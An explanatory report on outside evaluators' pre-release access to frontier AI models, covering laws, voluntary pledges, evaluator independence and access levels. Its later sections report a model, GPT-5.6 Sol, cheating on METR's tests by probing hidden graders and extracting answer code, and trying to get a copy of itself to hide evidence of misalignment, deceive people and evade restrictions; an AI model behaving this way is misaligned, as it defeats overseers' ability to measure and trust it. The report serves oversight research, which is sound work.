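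A developer may redact trade secrets from its published documents, along with details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish a required report and failing to follow the company's own framework. The new office can write further rules and consider additional publication requirements, so it might be able to clarify "substantially modified" without a new law.

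### Federal testing agreements

The federal government's most established form of early access is through testing agreements between CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, and five developers. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements, while Anthropic and OpenAI already had them. CAISI tests models for national security risks before public release, sometimes in classified settings, and developers supply versions with reduced safeguards. When it announced the new agreements, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

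These agreements have given officials access that independent researchers seldom get. But CAISI's more than 40 evaluations may not cover every major release, and the public cannot use classified results to judge a model. The companies also entered into the agreements voluntarily.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That is roughly the same as the EU code's 20 business days, and a third of the 90 days in earlier drafts of the order. Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary. The government did not at first publish the framework for these reviews, and in a coalition letter of 9 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged President Trump to release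 it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has followed the framework without seeing it.

The US Congress could turn some of these practices into duties. A pending Senate bill, S. 3952, has a section on AI evaluation tools and testbeds, but the section's heading describes its standards as voluntary. In the House of Representatives, *The Great American AI Act* (2026) appeared in June as a discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate for comment. Neither text creates duties for developers unless Congress passes it.

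### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a pledge at the White House, formally named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promise to take four voluntary steps, which include setting up "robust internal controls", having an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and having a board committee review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories added that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

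The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies promised only to "aim" for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

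The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The auditor's task is also unclear. In September it was to check the company's controls, but the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes it more broadly, as "to monitor model safety". An auditor could review controls by reading documents and interviewing staff without ever testing a model, so a company could keep its promise without giving anyone early access in the usual sense.

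The pledges also cover different groups of companies:

| Developer | EU code, safety chapter | CAISI agreement | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI (SpaceX) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Mistral AI | Yes | No | No |
| Meta, Nvidia | No | No | Yes |

### An example: a new personality, the same abilities

Suppose that in January 2027 a large developer that has signed all three pledges retrains a chatbot model, already in use, to make it warmer and more agreeable. The model scores no better than before in biology, hacking or programming. OpenAI made a broadly similar change in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it later withdrew.

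The EU code lists a change in a model's propensities through post-training as one ground for updating the Model Report, and the retraining made such a change. The developer still has to decide whether the change is material and whether it undermines the case for the model's safety. The code also requires every signatory to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", the large-scale distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. An agreeable model that people trust more might be better at this, even if its benchmark scores stay the same.

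If the developer concludes that the change undermines its safety case, it must reassess the model and finish the new report before releasing the change. Independent evaluators must take part unless the new version is "similarly safe or safer". The benchmark condition for that exception is easy to meet because the model's abilities have not risen. The outcome therefore depends on whether the developer expects the new personality to raise any risk materially. If it sees no such risk, it probably needs neither an immediate update nor outside testing. It can't skip its next six-monthly report by claiming that nothing has changed, but it could skip it by showing that the new version is similarly safe for every risk.

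In California and New York, whether the developer must publish a report depends on whether the model is now "substantially modified". A developer whose criteria for this refer only to dangerous capabilities would publish nothing. Even if it had to publish a report, it could fill in the required items on languages, intended uses and catastrophic risk without mentioning the new personality. The Future Society's proposal might not help either. The article opens with the GPT-4o update as a warning, but proposes full assessments only for updates that expand capabilities, add features or extend a model to new platforms.

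The federal arrangements add little, because CAISI's agreements and the executive order deal with national security testing before release, and this model is already public. The accord's auditor might ask whether the company's controls cover changes in behaviour, but the company has not promised to announce such changes.

The developer could therefore lawfully release the new personality without telling its users, as long as its judgement about the risk was reasonable. It could also hold itself to a higher standard by listing significant changes in behaviour among the criteria in its published framework. In New York, it would then risk a penalty if it made such a change without publishing a report.

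## Choosing who gets access

Different testers look for different things, so a developer's choice of testers largely determines which problems early access can reveal. The choice also affects how much anyone should trust a reassuring result. In most arrangements so far, the developer has made this choice alone.

### What each kind of tester can find

Government institutes can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and hacking, but developers have hesitated to give them access. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released models without first giving the UK's institute access. Developers reportedly feared setting a precedent for other countries. They also wanted to know how the institute would test a model, how long it would take and how it would give feedback. By August 2024, Google and Anthropic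 had let the institute run some tests, and CAISI in the US now has agreements with five developers.

Specialist evaluators use similar tests on one model after another, so they can judge whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. METR lists 15 reports of this kind since March 2023. It produced 12 with developers and three without any company's involvement. Those three covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. The main practical risk is a security breach, since a small organisation may hold confidential material from several rival companies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

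Academics who apply with their own proposals are the most likely to ask something the company has not thought of. They also require the most effort from the company, which has to read the proposals, vet strangers and trust universities to protect an unreleased model. Many also need free use of the model, since a thorough evaluation can take many queries.

Subject experts recognise dangerous or mistaken answers that a computer scientist would miss. Anthropic has worked with Thorn on child safety and with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections. It has also worked with Singaporean public bodies to test its models in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay. These experts may not know how to get the best performance out of a model, so a developer might pair them with a specialist evaluator. The developer also usually picks the subject. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers brought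 in outsiders before release mainly for risks that were already internal priorities.

Selected customers find failures that occur in ordinary use, as the blind testers at Be My Eyes did with GPT-4V. But these customers are a poor choice for judging whether a model is safe to release, because they often have a product that depends on it.

### OpenAI's open call

In December 2024, in *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to apply for access to its next frontier models and suggested two kinds of project. Researchers could build new evaluations of dangerous abilities or tendencies, or prepare controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model without further safeguards might seriously harm people or public security. OpenAI wanted the demonstrations to show scenarios that were impossible with the models and tools already in wide use. Its examples of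 suitable work were a comparison of AI agents with human experts at AI research, a set of tests for scheming, and AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents.

OpenAI called the access flexible and did not formally exclude any subject, but all its examples concerned severe misuse or models acting on their own. A researcher who studied bias or bad medical advice would have had to guess whether to apply. OpenAI also said the programme did not replace its formal safety testing or red teaming. The invitation did not give participants a say in whether a model was ready for release.

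Applications closed on 10 January 2025, only a few weeks after the call, with the winter holidays in between. OpenAI did not say in its notice how many people applied, whom it chose or what they found. Participants may have published work without mentioning the programme, but there is so far no good evidence from this round that an open call finds problems that invited testers miss. A developer that runs another open call could provide such evidence by publishing the number of applicants, the subjects it accepted and a list of the resulting papers.

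### From applications to named partners

OpenAI's call resembled an older kind of programme. Harrington and Vermeulen, with support from the Mozilla Foundation, mapped the arrangements at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection as of August 2024. They found documented cases of outside testing before release at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. OpenAI had recruited for its Red Teaming Network through a public call that stressed diversity of region and subject, but had published nothing about who was accepted.

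For models already on release, some companies gave researchers credits to pay for API use. The terms were modest:

- OpenAI took four to six weeks to process an application and did not reply to unsuccessful applicants.
- Anthropic offered $1,000 in credits. Its usual usage policy still applied, and researchers could not fine-tune the model.
- Through a US government pilot that shares computing resources with scientists, Anthropic also supported ten researchers, but only for climate projects. Research on Claude itself was out of scope.

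Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that developers acted as gatekeepers, free to favour research that matched their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They give stronger evidence that companies could do this than that any company rejected a researcher for being a critic. They also cite Longpre and colleagues, who had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped researchers get into its programmes.

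By late 2026 the most prominent arrangements were with organisations that the developers had selected individually. Anthropic was working with METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI had named four embedded evaluators. These organisations can see far more than an academic with $1,000 in credits, but other researchers have no obvious way to apply for the same access. The EU code, by contrast, requires signatories to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, but only for access after release.

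Harrington and Vermeulen would rather have an independent body choose the researchers. They discuss several designs that give the developer different amounts of control. A review board could assess research proposals and recommend some of them, with the company making the final decision. Alternatively, a developer could give several trusted organisations their own API keys to share among researchers they know, and hold each organisation responsible for misuse. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers social media, offers a stricter model. Under Article 40(4), a platform can reject a vetted researcher's request only if it does not have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger the platform's security or confidential information.

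### Tests of independence

Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Equity is the easiest of these to check, because a declaration of shareholdings would reveal it. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest, since they could lose money by reporting something that delays a launch.

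Whether to pay outside assessors is harder to judge, and the main organisations disagree. OpenAI offers all of its assessors compensation, as money, API credits or both, because it thinks the field needs stable funding. Some decline it, and OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. It is funded mainly by donors such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office.

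METR can afford to refuse developers' money because it has large donors. According to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A university group or small firm without such donors may have to accept the developer's money or turn down the work, so a rule against all payment would leave very few evaluators.

METR accepts free tokens, the units by which companies charge for using their models. An evaluator needs tokens to test a model, so it would be odd to count those as a fee. But METR also uses free tokens that it would otherwise have to buy for its own research and engineering. The policy would be clearer if METR separated the two uses and published the value of each.

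An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, though it said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but a firm that has built Claude into its own work has reasons to want the product to stay available and well regarded.

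### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. It set out five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements with each other and with its staff.
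- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter, and companies should redact their reports only for narrow reasons and within a time limit.
- Companies should not retaliate over unwelcome findings, for example through lawsuits, and evaluators should know that their funding will continue.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk work, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

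Accenture's use of Claude Code seems to fall under the letter's ban on other significant business with the company. Anthropic's direct funding could be acceptable to the Forum, which objects only to payment that depends on the findings.

The Forum lets companies choose their evaluators, which can undermine the other protections because a developer could meet all five conditions and still pick organisations it expects to be lenient. The signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also staff of METR, SecureBio and the evaluator Transluce, which stand to get this kind of work. The Forum also asks for broader access for independent researchers and says that embedded evaluation should not replace it.

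### Whether METR is too close to Anthropic

METR turns down developers' money, but its independence has drawn the sharpest criticism. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised employee-like access to evaluators such as METR, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, mainly because of personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

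Gyges also objects to METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded the organisation from which METR split off. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant this money for METR but admits having no proof. Gyges further objects to the free tokens, to METR's small size (about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic), and to Anthropic's power to end METR's access at any time, which a bank does not have over its regulator.

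METR's public list of updates shows no direct reply to Gyges's article between its publication and early November. METR had already made part of the same point in an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It said it had not intended to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. At that time it saw its priority as developing the science of evaluations.

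METR's published work is better evidence against the charge that it is biased than against the charge that it is weak. It published its original review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report alongside an updated one, and explained the differences (METR, 2026). In March one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In November METR was open about Anthropic's redactions to its assessment. An organisation that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have kept quiet about the vulnerabilities and the redactions. But METR still cannot compel the company to do anything, so Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is overstated.

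Ties can also affect judgement unintentionally, and a few critical reports don't rule that out. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would be cheap for an organisation with $71 million in new commitments. Anthropic could also use evaluators with different conflicts of interest. METR has social and philanthropic links to Anthropic but no commercial ones, while Accenture's known link is commercial. A conclusion that both reached independently would deserve more trust than one reached by either alone.

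### Safe harbour for everyone else

Most researchers will never get an invitation. Those who lack industry contacts or work on topics that developers consider a low priority have to study released models through ordinary accounts, and their work can get them banned. A researcher testing whether a model will produce forbidden material has to ask for it, and the company's monitoring software can't distinguish this from an attack. Midjourney closed several paid accounts, without refunds, after researchers used them to test whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted material.

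A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to ban or sue people who test its models in good faith. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a proposal by Longpre and colleagues for handling these researchers' accounts. A researcher registers a profile and a research plan in advance. If the monitoring software later flags the account, staff compare its activity with the plan and check whether the researcher has reported flaws responsibly. A quick appeal to an independent reviewer would correct mistakes. Registration lets the company see a critic's plans, though, and could become another form of selection if staff were slow to accept people they disliked.

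The promise not to sue matters because the law is unclear. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and lets companies sue for losses. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Act, ruling that people entitled to use a database do not break this law by using it for an improper purpose. The test is whether the "gate" to the information was open to them. By that reasoning, a researcher who gets a model to produce forbidden text through a normal account has arguably broken only the terms of service. The Department of Justice has also said it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the Act, but this policy does not bind companies, which could also sue under US copyright law if a researcher gets around technical protections. EU law encourages member states to protect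 security researchers but does not require them to.

In 2024, only two of the six companies in the study, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an explicit safe harbour for security research, such as finding a way into the company's servers. Harrington and Vermeulen could not tell whether any company's promise also covered safety research, such as getting a model to explain how to make a poison. A useful policy has to name both security and safety research.

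Companies can choose to suspend their usual enforcement. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere supplied models for a public red-teaming event with 2,244 participants. The organisers provided secure laptops, and the companies set high usage limits and did not ban people for inappropriate prompts. An online safe harbour would be harder to run, because the company can't see who is using the model and a criminal could pose as a researcher.

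### Releases to partners only

Safe harbour protects only people who can already use the model. It doesn't help researchers who are left out when a developer releases a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Companies may have good reasons to limit a release. If a model is unusually good at hacking, for instance, a limited release gives defenders time to fix their systems before attackers can use the model.

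A researcher without a partner's account cannot check anything the company or its partners report. Partners are not necessarily independent evaluators, because they may have joined to protect their own software or prepare a product. METR's list of model evaluations has no report on Mythos Preview, though outsiders may have tested the model without appearing there.

A developer can limit a release without shutting out independent research. It could reserve some places for researchers who have no commercial interest in the model and let an outside body fill those places. It could also publish the names of all partners and the criteria for choosing them. The researchers would have to accept the same security rules as the partners. Some universities could not meet those rules, but their researchers could work on the developer's premises or through a controlled interface.

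## Choosing what evaluators may use and see

Once a developer has chosen its evaluators, it has to decide what they may do with the model and what to tell them about it. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but leaves developers to work out what each test needs. Charnock and colleagues split the decision into three parts: how much of the model the evaluator can access, how much non-public information the evaluator gets, and how long the work can last. A developer can be generous with one of these and strict with another, for example by supplying a version without safeguards for only three days.

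### What outputs can reveal

Evaluators without early access have to test the public product after release. Its filters may block dangerous questions, which hides what the model can do, and its request limits may leave evaluators with too few results to draw conclusions.

Black-box access before release can remove both obstacles. The evaluator still only sends prompts and reads outputs, but Charnock and colleagues include several useful extras in this level of access. A developer can supply several checkpoints, a helpful-only version of the model and the raw chain of thought. It can also let the evaluator switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers.

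A helpful-only version lets an evaluator avoid refusals, but it doesn't show how well the released product's safeguards work, so the evaluator needs the ordinary version too. OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards. By default, however, it supplies models meant for public use, and it gives deeper access when an evaluation needs it. An evaluator should settle whether deeper access is needed before the work starts, since the two sides may disagree.

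The chain of thought helps evaluators tell whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it, was avoiding the request, or was deliberately scoring low. In 2025 an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning for METR. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped to show that the model was unlikely to be deliberately scoring low, and also exposed many cases of cheating. The evidence is weaker if the developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, because the model may have learned to leave such reasoning out. Evaluators who read the chain of thought therefore also need to know how the developer trained the model.

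An evaluator with several checkpoints can find out when in training a behaviour appeared. But the main limitation remains with any set of black-box tools: an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model behave differently when they appear in a prompt).

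### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

Even with the right prompt, a model may misbehave only occasionally. If it does so with probability p on each independent run, the chance that it never does so in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, p is 0.001. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the evaluator needs 0.999^n to be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), so the evaluator needs at least 2,995 runs, or about 3,000.

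| Independent runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

An evaluator limited to 500 runs would probably miss a behaviour that occurs about once in 1,000 runs. Yet if users gave the released model a million similar tasks a day, the behaviour would occur about 1,000 times. An evaluator would need ten times as many runs to have the same chance of seeing a behaviour ten times rarer.

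Running a short question 3,000 times is cheap and quick, but it is much harder to run an AI agent 3,000 times on a task that takes an hour. If the developer allows ten runs at a time, the test takes 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, and outside evaluators have sometimes had only a week. With 100 runs at a time, it takes 30 hours. The developer and evaluators should therefore agree on the rarest behaviour they need to detect and set the query limit high enough to detect it, instead of applying an ordinary customer's limit.

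Seeing a behaviour once also doesn't show how common it is. One sighting in 3,000 runs is consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 120,000 and 1 in 540, at 95% confidence. If the evaluator sees nothing in 3,000 runs, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but only under the conditions tested. Repeating one prompt 3,000 times doesn't measure the rate for other prompts. And if the model can recognise a test, it may misbehave more often in real use.

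### What probabilities and fine-tuning add

Grey-box access lets an evaluator see how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, so one run can sometimes replace thousands. For example, if a model has a 0.001 probability of answering "yes" when asked whether it would help with an attack, the evaluator can read that number directly instead of estimating it from repeated runs. Even when the behaviour of interest doesn't correspond exactly to one token, the probabilities make estimates less noisy, so the evaluator needs fewer samples.

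This shortcut rarely works for long agent tasks. A model could sabotage a program in many ways, using different words each time, so no single token probability covers them all. The evaluator still needs a high query limit for such tasks.

Some grey-box arrangements also let evaluators control how the software picks tokens. Bucknall and Trager give the example of the temperature setting. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and higher values make unlikely tokens more common. Evaluators can vary the temperature to check whether a developer's published result depends on a favourable setting.

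Fine-tuning is probably the most valuable addition at this level. Safety training often teaches a model to withhold knowledge without removing it, and further training on well-chosen examples can bring that knowledge out. It can also reveal abilities that a model hides by deliberately scoring low. This gives the evaluator a better estimate of the worst the model could do, though still not a guaranteed maximum. Fine-tuning is especially important when the developer will let users do it themselves, either by publishing the weights or by offering fine-tuning through its API, because testing only the original version would miss the versions that attackers are likely to build.

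Evaluators can also ask to see how the safety classifiers respond to each prompt and answer. Otherwise, a request blocked by a classifier looks much like a refusal by the model, and the evaluator has to guess which safeguard worked. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with classifier scores and known vulnerabilities.

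### What white-box access adds

With white-box access, an evaluator can inspect and modify what happens inside the model as it produces an answer. Bucknall and Trager treat inspecting and modifying as separate permissions, so a developer could let an evaluator inspect the model without letting them modify it.

An evaluator who inspects activations may detect something that the model never puts into words. The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the activations. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task). Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. An evaluator could use such a probe to check a model for reward hacking even when its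 written reasoning shows no sign of it.

An evaluator who can modify activations can test whether a pattern in them affects the model's behaviour. For example, weakening a pattern linked to refusal might reveal an ability that no prompt had brought out. Gradients, which show how small changes would affect the model's output, let the evaluator search for weaknesses systematically instead of guessing at prompts. White-box access also includes fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula whose value training minimises. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples the evaluator supplies, and a custom loss function lets the evaluator also penalise or encourage particular behaviours.

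Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate results, but the evidence comes from models with public weights. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model. The methods should also work on closed models, which operate in broadly similar ways, but nobody had shown how much they would add to a real pre-release test. White-box access also carries the greatest risk of leaks, which a developer can reduce by keeping the model on its own servers or having evaluators work on site.

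The boundaries between the levels are not settled either. Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning and some views of activations as grey-box, although people often call both white-box. They also class logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities, as grey-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues include them at the lowest of their own levels. Because readers may understand "grey-box access" differently, a developer that describes its testing in a system card should list exactly what evaluators could do.

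### What the developer tells the evaluator

Evaluators can use a model more effectively if they know how the developer built it and plans to deploy it. Charnock and colleagues divide this non-public information into four types and describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each.

For training data, minimal disclosure covers the topics the developer excluded and the dual-use topics (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) it included. Substantial disclosure adds the proportion of dual-use material and an estimate of how much got past the filters. Comprehensive disclosure describes the datasets' contents in detail and lets evaluators run controlled searches of them. Such information helps evaluators decide what to test. If a developer says it removed virology papers, for instance, an evaluator can test whether the model learned the subject anyway.

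Deployment information starts with the system prompt and the tools the model can use. Fuller disclosure adds settings such as the temperature, and then the scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent by feeding it instructions and carrying out its actions. Scaffolding can change a model's score considerably, so an evaluator who tests without it may underestimate the product. Brundage and colleagues also warn that readers may assume a result from one configuration applies to another. A developer might later add a tool or loosen a filter without changing the model, so a report should state the configuration tested.

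At a minimum, a developer can tell an evaluator whether its own evaluations contradict the evaluator's findings. During METR's GPT-5 evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement takes little effort to provide and may expose an obvious conflict, but the evaluator has to take the developer's word for it. An evaluator can spot a weak test if it has a description of the methods, and can see whether a low score reflects a real limit or a badly run experiment if it has full transcripts.

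Developers can give evaluators a list of safeguards, details of their design and measured accuracy, or the classifiers themselves and the data used to train them. The most detailed information would be valuable to an attacker, so developers have good reason to share it with few people.

These kinds of access can partly make up for each other. An evaluator with little time can get firmer results from token probabilities, because they reduce the number of samples needed. But hundreds of pages of documents are of little use to someone with three days. Information also cannot always replace access to the model. Even an evaluator who has seen the whole training dataset could miss a backdoor that white-box tools would make easier to find.

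### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these choices into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and a switch for classifiers | Minimal | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
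| AL2 | Adds token probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning and classifier responses | Substantial | At least 20 business days | A model with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients, custom loss functions and direct access to classifiers | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | A model with a step change in capabilities, especially if the release decision depends on the results |

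They also consider AL3 suitable when privacy-preserving tools can reliably protect the model during white-box tests. They think developers could offer AL2 now, which seems reasonable because companies have already provided fine-tuning, sampling controls and token probabilities in some form.

The labels do not describe the levels precisely. AL1 supposedly involves "minimal" information, but it includes the design and performance of safety filters, which the same paper elsewhere counts as substantial. AL2 requires no more information about training data than AL1 does, because no company appeared to have disclosed more. Giving black-box access for one week is not enough to meet AL1, so AL1 is not an especially low bar. The levels are also based on public information, so they may not reflect what companies provide in private.

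The developer has to choose an access level before the evaluation has shown how capable the model is, so it may underestimate the model and give evaluators only the access meant for a minor update. A sensible arrangement would start with AL1 and specify in advance which results would entitle evaluators to more access. For example, a high score on a quick biology test, or signs of deliberate underperformance, could trigger fine-tuning access. The schedule would have to leave time for the extra work.

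The assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, measure how confident an auditor can be about the company as a whole. Their second level combines grey-box access with months of work, internal records and staff interviews. The auditor also develops statistical signatures of the model to confirm that the company deployed the version examined. The third level involves white-box access and an engagement lasting several years. An evaluator could therefore have AL3 access to one model and still know too little about the company to give high assurance.

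### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, under an agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text. OpenAI provided:

- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, both through an API
- the model's raw chain of thought
- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for programming agents, for outside assessors
- updated answers to important questions from an earlier METR questionnaire about risk

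OpenAI also shared benchmark scores and reports of incidents inside the company. This was more than many evaluators have had before a release, and it included information that METR could not have learned by prompting the model. The listed access to the model was still black-box in Charnock and colleagues' terms, because METR could read its outputs and reasoning but not its activations.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, a measure it had introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

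GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

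The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment has a different flaw. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

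METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It had obtained a more usable result from its tests seven months earlier, when it put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. By June the best models were close to the limits of the tests. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite used for Sol would take a person eight hours or longer, so losing even a few of these to cheating could change the result a great deal.

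More access to the model would have solved only part of this problem. Probes on its activations might have caught cheating that METR missed, but they would not have shown whether the model could have finished the same task honestly. To find that out, METR would have needed more long tasks, tasks with fewer loopholes, or new runs with clearer instructions, since it believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. These mainly require time and a generous query limit. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported from METR's evaluations of public models that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

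METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This conclusion relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on the other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI. It may well be right, but it is weaker evidence than a direct measurement by an outsider would have been.

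OpenAI reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and that it attempted to deceive people or get around restrictions at a higher rate. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But if a later model showed far fewer problems, METR would not know whether it behaved better or had learned to evade the monitoring. METR wrote that a traditional test before release cannot settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

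Such access doesn't guarantee a firm answer either. METR had employee-like access for its October 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reported that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

### Reviewing the developer's experiments

Some experiments are too expensive for outsiders to run. In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiment and outside experts examine its design, data and conclusions. The reviewers may not need to use the model, but they need detailed records.

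OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. Ordinary tests of their refusals were not enough, because anyone could retrain the models after release. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune them to reach the "High" capability level in its safety framework, in areas such as biology or hacking. It did the fine-tuning itself, since few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary equipment and expertise.

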